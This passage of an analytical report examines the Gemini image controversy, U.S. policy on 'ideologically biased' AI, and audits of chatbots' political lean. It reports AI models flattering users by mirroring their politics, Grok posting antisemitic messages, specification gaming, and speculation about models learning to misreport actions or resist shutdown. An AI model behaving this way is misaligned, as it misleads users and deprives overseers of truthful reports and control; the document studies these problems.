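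OMB had exempted national security systems while encouraging agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a January 2026 memo, writing that the department must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interfered with truthful answers. He ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quoted a commentary's question about what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. Those are judgments under uncertainty, and a model can make them badly without any political slant.

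Enforcement has been much less visible than paperwork. In March 2026, Hickok wrote in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the administration had taken no action under the policy. She criticised OMB for relying on vendors' own evaluations and for letting existing contracts continue largely unreviewed. xAI, for instance, had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency. She also objected that complaints about bad outputs go to the vendor. That is only partly true, because OMB requires agencies to set up reporting processes for their own staff, but the public has no equivalent.

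Grok is the obvious test of whether officials apply the rule evenly. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages praising Hitler, days before xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation later warned OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. As of March 2026, Grok was still available on a Pentagon platform with more than three million users.

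Anthropic, by contrast, faced action, but not under Order 14319. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the White House was preparing a separate order to remove the company's AI from government, after Trump said his administration would not use "woke" AI. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply chain risk. The episode somewhat supports Secreto's worry about keeping the government's favor, because the White House could act against a company it called "woke" without using the order's principles or its period for correcting faults.

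### "Orwellian AI" and state laws

Later in 2025, Sacks began to speak of "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that distorts the truth to suit those in power. He now criticized state legislation as well as Google. A Colorado law passed in 2024 requires companies that use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, which can include unequal effects on different groups. Sacks argued that developers would have to build DEI into their models to comply.

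In November, Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) described a draft order to challenge state AI laws in court and attach conditions to federal grants. The draft gave Sacks a role in most of the work it assigned to agencies. In December, Trump signed an order on state AI laws. He complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", as quoted in GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, and argued that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results.

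The comparison with Gemini is weaker here. A false picture of George Washington misrepresents a fact, while a lender that changes its model because the model rejects too many applicants from one group is changing a decision rule. The change may make the model less accurate at predicting who will repay, but the lender hasn't necessarily told anyone anything untrue. Sacks's argument is strongest where a law would make a developer alter the prediction itself and present it as the model's unaltered estimate.

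The campaign group Demand Progress objected to overriding the states for a different reason. It called state laws "our best defense" against sexual deepfakes, chatbots that harm children, and poorly made algorithms used in employment and health care. Most of these harms have nothing to do with ideological bias, so even someone who accepts Sacks's view of Colorado could want to keep many of the other laws.

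### Sacks's departure and the safety accord

Sacks said on 26 March 2026 that he was leaving the adviser's post because his time as a special government employee had run out, Reuters reported. But a senior White House adviser said he would keep his AI duties, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. Either way, he kept some influence. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named him and Kratsios co-chairs of the president's science and technology council. Its members include his fellow host David Friedberg, Andreessen and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. In May, Sacks discussed a planned order on AI and cybersecurity with Trump before its signing fell through, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's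 top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Krishnan was due to leave at the end of June.

By autumn 2026, the White House was asking AI companies to do more about safety. On 29 September, Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. It covers independent audits and protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December, the companies agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

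The accord doesn't contradict Order 14319, because unintended access to computer systems is a matter of AI safety in the older sense, not of content rules. Under the order, an agency can end a contract over a biased chatbot, using evidence that comes mostly from the vendor. The accord's safety commitments, by contrast, are voluntary. They provide for outside auditors, but the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

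## How well the argument holds up

The hosts make three claims: that Gemini's pictures expressed its makers' ideology, that chatbots lean left and Google would hide this lean rather than fix it, and that this kind of bias is the real problem of AI safety. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

### Carelessness or intent

Google denied intent from the start. Raghavan wrote that the company had not wanted Gemini to create inaccurate images, historical or otherwise. *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports a blunter account that Brin gave soon afterward. "We definitely messed up on the image generation," he told an audience in San Francisco, mostly blaming a lack of thorough testing. He said Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not meant it to. He thought any chatbot, including Grok, would give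 some answers that felt far left if people tested it deeply enough.

In *Google's Gemini Tells Us Exactly What's Wrong with Silicon Valley*, Baker (2024), a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, called the pictures "entirely deliberate" efforts to give users what Google thought they should want. He also blamed a combination of "hubris and incompetence", but if Google planned the results, incompetence is not needed to explain them.

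Much of the dispute is about what was "deliberate". Google chose to vary the people in Gemini's images and, if Solana's sources are right, may have known before launch that its rule for doing so went too far. But nobody has produced evidence that anyone at Google wanted a picture of a Black soldier in Nazi uniform, which offends almost everybody, including the people diversity policies are supposed to help.

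Google's internal records could settle more of this. If the instructions for rewriting prompts contained an exception for history that didn't work, the careless-tuning account is right. If testers tried prompts for popes and Vikings and reported the results, and managers released the feature anyway on principle, Baker's account is closer to the truth. If the managers released it because of a deadline instead, neither account is quite right. In March 2024, a House committee asked Google for documents about Gemini's image generation.

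Outsiders could also have tested Gemini by asking for pictures of groups who were not white, such as samurai or Zulu warriors. If its rule simply ignored history, some of the people in those pictures should have been white. Even this test would have been imperfect, because an engineer correcting a model that draws mostly white people might reasonably write a rule that only adds people who aren't white.

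Gemini's refusal to draw a white couple is harder for Google to explain than the Viking images, because the request wasn't about history. Something in the system treated "white" as a sensitive word but not "Chinese". This may have been an accident, for instance if Google had trained a filter to block requests from white supremacists and it blocked far too many others. But the refusal is still better evidence than the Viking images that the makers' assumptions had got into the product.

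### Measuring the lean

Most researchers who have measured chatbots' politics find that they lean left. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews several such audits. In one, 24 models took eleven political orientation tests, and most came out left of centre. In another, 76% of 43 models favoured the Democratic side in the 2024 presidential race. Tests written for humans are poorly suited to measuring models, but other methods give similar results. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real parliamentary votes and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a clear bias against right-conservative parties.

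So the hosts were right that a lean exists. The measurements disagree about how much of it Google's models have.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published one of the most favourable results for Google in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Anthropic asked each model for help with the same topic from two opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model scored badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave even-handed help on 97% of 1,350 pairs of prompts, compared with 96% for Grok 4, 95% and 94% for Anthropic's two models, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

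Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. Fortune (2025) noted that the administration's procurement rules and complaints about bias had become business risks for AI companies. Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to grade the answers. But Claude's grades put a competitor first, and GPT-5's even-handedness ratings matched Claude's 92% of the time. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic tested Gemini without a system prompt and with single short requests, which isn't how people use the chatbot.

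Three political scientists, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, asked the public instead. In their study, 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 judgements in all (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Google's models were again the least slanted. On average, people could not distinguish them from neutral, and saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's.

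This method measures what people notice. An answer can look neutral but be wrong, or look slanted because the facts favour one side. Hall acknowledged this problem, though the topics were mostly conflicts of values, such as the death penalty, which facts alone don't settle. A survey of readers would also miss a slant too subtle for them to see, which is what Sacks predicted.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) got a much less favorable result for Google when they gave six models standard political questionnaires in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. All six leaned left, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 for furthest left on the Political Compass, at −1.23 on a scale from −2 to +2.

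They then put the same questions to the models, adding only a sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and Gemini moved to +0.50, right of centre. Without that sentence, the models had been closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of 500 questions that divide the American parties. That share fell to 14–43%, depending on the model, when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose only to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

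Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the left lean to a model's guess about who is asking when it is given only a questionnaire. When they had the models describe that person, 94% of the answers named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. The models also predicted that this person would prefer the Democratic answer 75% of the time. So a questionnaire may partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to suit the academic it assumes is asking. Models' reports about their own reasoning are unreliable, and the left lean still appears when nobody states an identity, but the lean clearly depends on who is asking.

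These results can all be true. Suppose one user asks Gemini for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another asks for an essay against it. Both get good essays, so Gemini passes Anthropic's test. A third asks for a summary of the debate and gets a balanced one, so readers see no slant. A researcher allows only "agree" or "disagree" as an answer, and Gemini answers "agree". The tests also used different versions of Gemini, so their results can't be compared exactly.

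Sacks expected Google to only hide the lean. All-In Predictions graded this forecast twice, because it appears in two passages of the episode, once as right and once as ambiguous. Ambiguous is the better grade, because a proper check would need the same test on Gemini before and after February 2024. The 97% score and the public's ratings count against Sacks, since matched requests should expose a slant nobody notices in a single answer. The questionnaire result fits his forecast better, but a model from a Chinese company gave equally left-wing answers, so Google's internal culture can't be the whole explanation.

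The lean that so many companies' models share probably comes partly from the text they all train on and partly from the training that follows. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models scored markedly more culturally progressive than open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. This gives the hosts some support, because companies that do a lot of additional tuning make most closed models, though the two groups differ in other ways too. But the Polarization Research Lab study found that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, which suggests that any ideology is not very deeply built in.

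The choice of test matters a great deal to a government buyer. Hall complained in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration had demanded freedom from ideological bias without explaining how to define or measure it. A vendor can submit whichever result looks best, and Google would presumably choose the 97%.

### What happened to Grok

Elon Musk's xAI presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, so Grok shows what happens when a developer steers the other way. At first this made little difference, and people in the survey of 10,007 Americans saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's.

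In 2025 Grok's answers moved to the right. That July it praised Hitler on X, and xAI blamed instructions not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. If that explanation is right, the failure closely resembles Gemini's. Google wanted variety and xAI wanted bluntness, and both wrote a broad rule without the exceptions an employee would have made, for history in Google's case and for Nazism in xAI's.

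Subtler distortions have outlasted the scandal. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok 4.3 moved towards the views of conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers, whereas the older Grok 3 had accommodated both. On climate change, where the scientific evidence is clear, Grok yielded to sceptics more than any other system.

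The abortion result is a political asymmetry, and people will disagree about how bad it is. The climate result, from a company whose owner often talks about truth, is a failure of accuracy, which is what the hosts accused Google of sacrificing.

Grok's average position hardly changed between the two versions, so an audit that reported only an average would have missed the change. A chatbot that refuses every question about abortion, one that always gives a balanced answer and one that tells each user what they want to hear can all average 5 out of 10. Timoneda found models close to two of these cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mirrored every user, while Google's open-weight model Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Gemma is a different model from Gemini, so this result doesn't settle how Google's chatbot behaves.

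A policy of neutrality also does not guarantee equal treatment. When asked about abortion, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, although it did not adopt the conservatives' views.

### Whether bias is the real safety problem

The best support for the hosts' third and most ambitious claim is the number of people involved. Timoneda puts the monthly users of OpenAI and Google at more than 900 million each, based on company figures that count activity in different ways. He also cites experiments in which conversations with AI changed people's preferences between candidates and reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. A developer can change what all these users are told without announcing it, and no outside body checks the political content. People would worry about a newspaper with that circulation,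 even though its readers could compare copies.

In an interview for Politico's *Can AI solve the problems it creates?* (2026), Sacks also argued that an AI taught to lie could lie about its own actions.

This argument deserves to be taken seriously. Developers train models by rewarding some answers over others. If they reward a model for asserting something that conflicts with the rest of what it has learned, it might learn only to give a particular answer on that topic, or it might learn to tell the people in charge whatever they want to hear. The second lesson would be disastrous in a model that runs a company's computers and has to report truthfully whether it stayed within its permissions.

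But Gemini's pictures are a poor example of it. Imagen 2 drew what its prompt described, and the model that rewrote users' prompts very probably followed its instructions. Neither model had to produce a claim that contradicted what it had learned. Users were misled because Google did not show them the rewritten prompt. That is a reason to object to Google's design, but it has little to do with what either model learned about honesty.

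Flattery fits Sacks's argument better. Timoneda explains that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer agreeable ones, so models learn to agree with users. This could teach the broad lesson without any political instruction. Gemini was not following a DEI policy when it moved from left to right after a user claimed to be a Republican. Flattery is at least as good a reason as "woke" rules to fear that AI will learn to lie.

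The third claim also merges problems that need different solutions. A politically neutral chatbot could still help a criminal break into a bank or resist its operators' attempts to switch it off, and preventing those things wouldn't remove the slant from a chatbot that had one. Sacks also didn't rank the dangers as the claim requires. According to Benzinga, he told Politico that the most credible danger was government surveillance and control of information, ahead of a rogue superintelligence. That danger comes from people misusing a working system, so testing chatbots for progressive opinions would do little to prevent it.

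In the same interview he connected Gemini's images to President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said promoted DEI values in models. The timing makes this a weak explanation, because OpenAI was already adding ethnicities to users' requests in July 2022, more than a year before Biden signed the order.

Gemini's images can also be connected to AI safety without taking a view on Google's politics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* treats them as "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the literal wording of an objective but misses its purpose. Google wanted a useful variety of people when the user had left the choice open, but the specification seems to have been closer to "add an ethnicity if the user hasn't named one". Gemini followed that specification even when asked for Vikings, and produced images that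 nobody at Google had wanted.

The term slightly understates Google's mistake. In the usual examples, a system finds a loophole that its designers could not easily have foreseen, but anyone who typed "pope" could see this one. Gemini may just have had a badly written rule. It is still an alignment failure in the ordinary sense, because the system did what it was tuned to do and its makers wanted something else.

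On this reading, better values at Google would not have been enough, because a team with impeccable politics could have released an equally absurd product with the same deadline and methods. xAI did release one, with different politics. Baker's guests Jim Dempsey and Mark MacCarthy raised a similar worry from the critics' side when they asked whether people can trust AI developers who say they have installed guardrails.

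The comparison has limits. Users found Gemini's fault within weeks because anyone could see it, and Google switched the feature off in a day. Researchers who study loss of control worry most about faults that testers can't see and systems that operators can't switch off. Gemini is evidence that a large company can release a system without checking its most obvious behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about how a capable system would behave if it had reasons to hide something.

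In the episode of 30 May 2025, the hosts agreed more than once that existential risk from AI is real, while accusing people who campaign about it of wanting government control. They can accept the risk and still dispute the remedies, but accepting it is hard to reconcile with the idea that political bias is the real safety problem and the rest is a distraction.

### What became of the forecasts

The hosts' predictions about the market have held up less well than their observations about bias. The affair initially set off a $90 billion sell-off in the shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but users did not leave. The Gemini app had more than 450 million monthly users by mid-2025 and about 650 million by that autumn, according to figures collected by All-In Predictions, and Timoneda's 2026 figure is higher still. However, Friedberg expected Google to lose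 customers only if it failed to improve, and Gemini's worst behaviour did disappear.

Alphabet was worth just under $4 trillion in November 2025, well short of Palihapitiya's $10 trillion. This doesn't refute him, because Google had not visibly tried his data-licensing plan, and he gave no date.

The hosts were right that many competing open models would appear, from companies such as Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but wrong that they would win. According to one 2025 study cited by All-In Predictions, open models had about 20% of usage and only 4% of revenue. According to another source, they handled 13% of companies' AI workloads, and that share was falling. Open models cost much less to run, but companies stayed with closed ones because open models performed worse, were difficult to integrate and raised compliance concerns.

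Friedberg predicted that a general question-and-answer service could succeed only if users could adjust it to their own values, but ChatGPT and Gemini grew enormously without any such control. Users can set the tone or let the chatbot remember facts about them, but there is no setting for politics.

Yet chatbots do adjust their politics to the user. After a little small talk, GPT-5.5 gave liberals and conservatives different answers on abortion without users having to choose a setting. Friedberg wanted users to know what filter they were getting and to be able to change it, but they have got personalisation without that knowledge or control.
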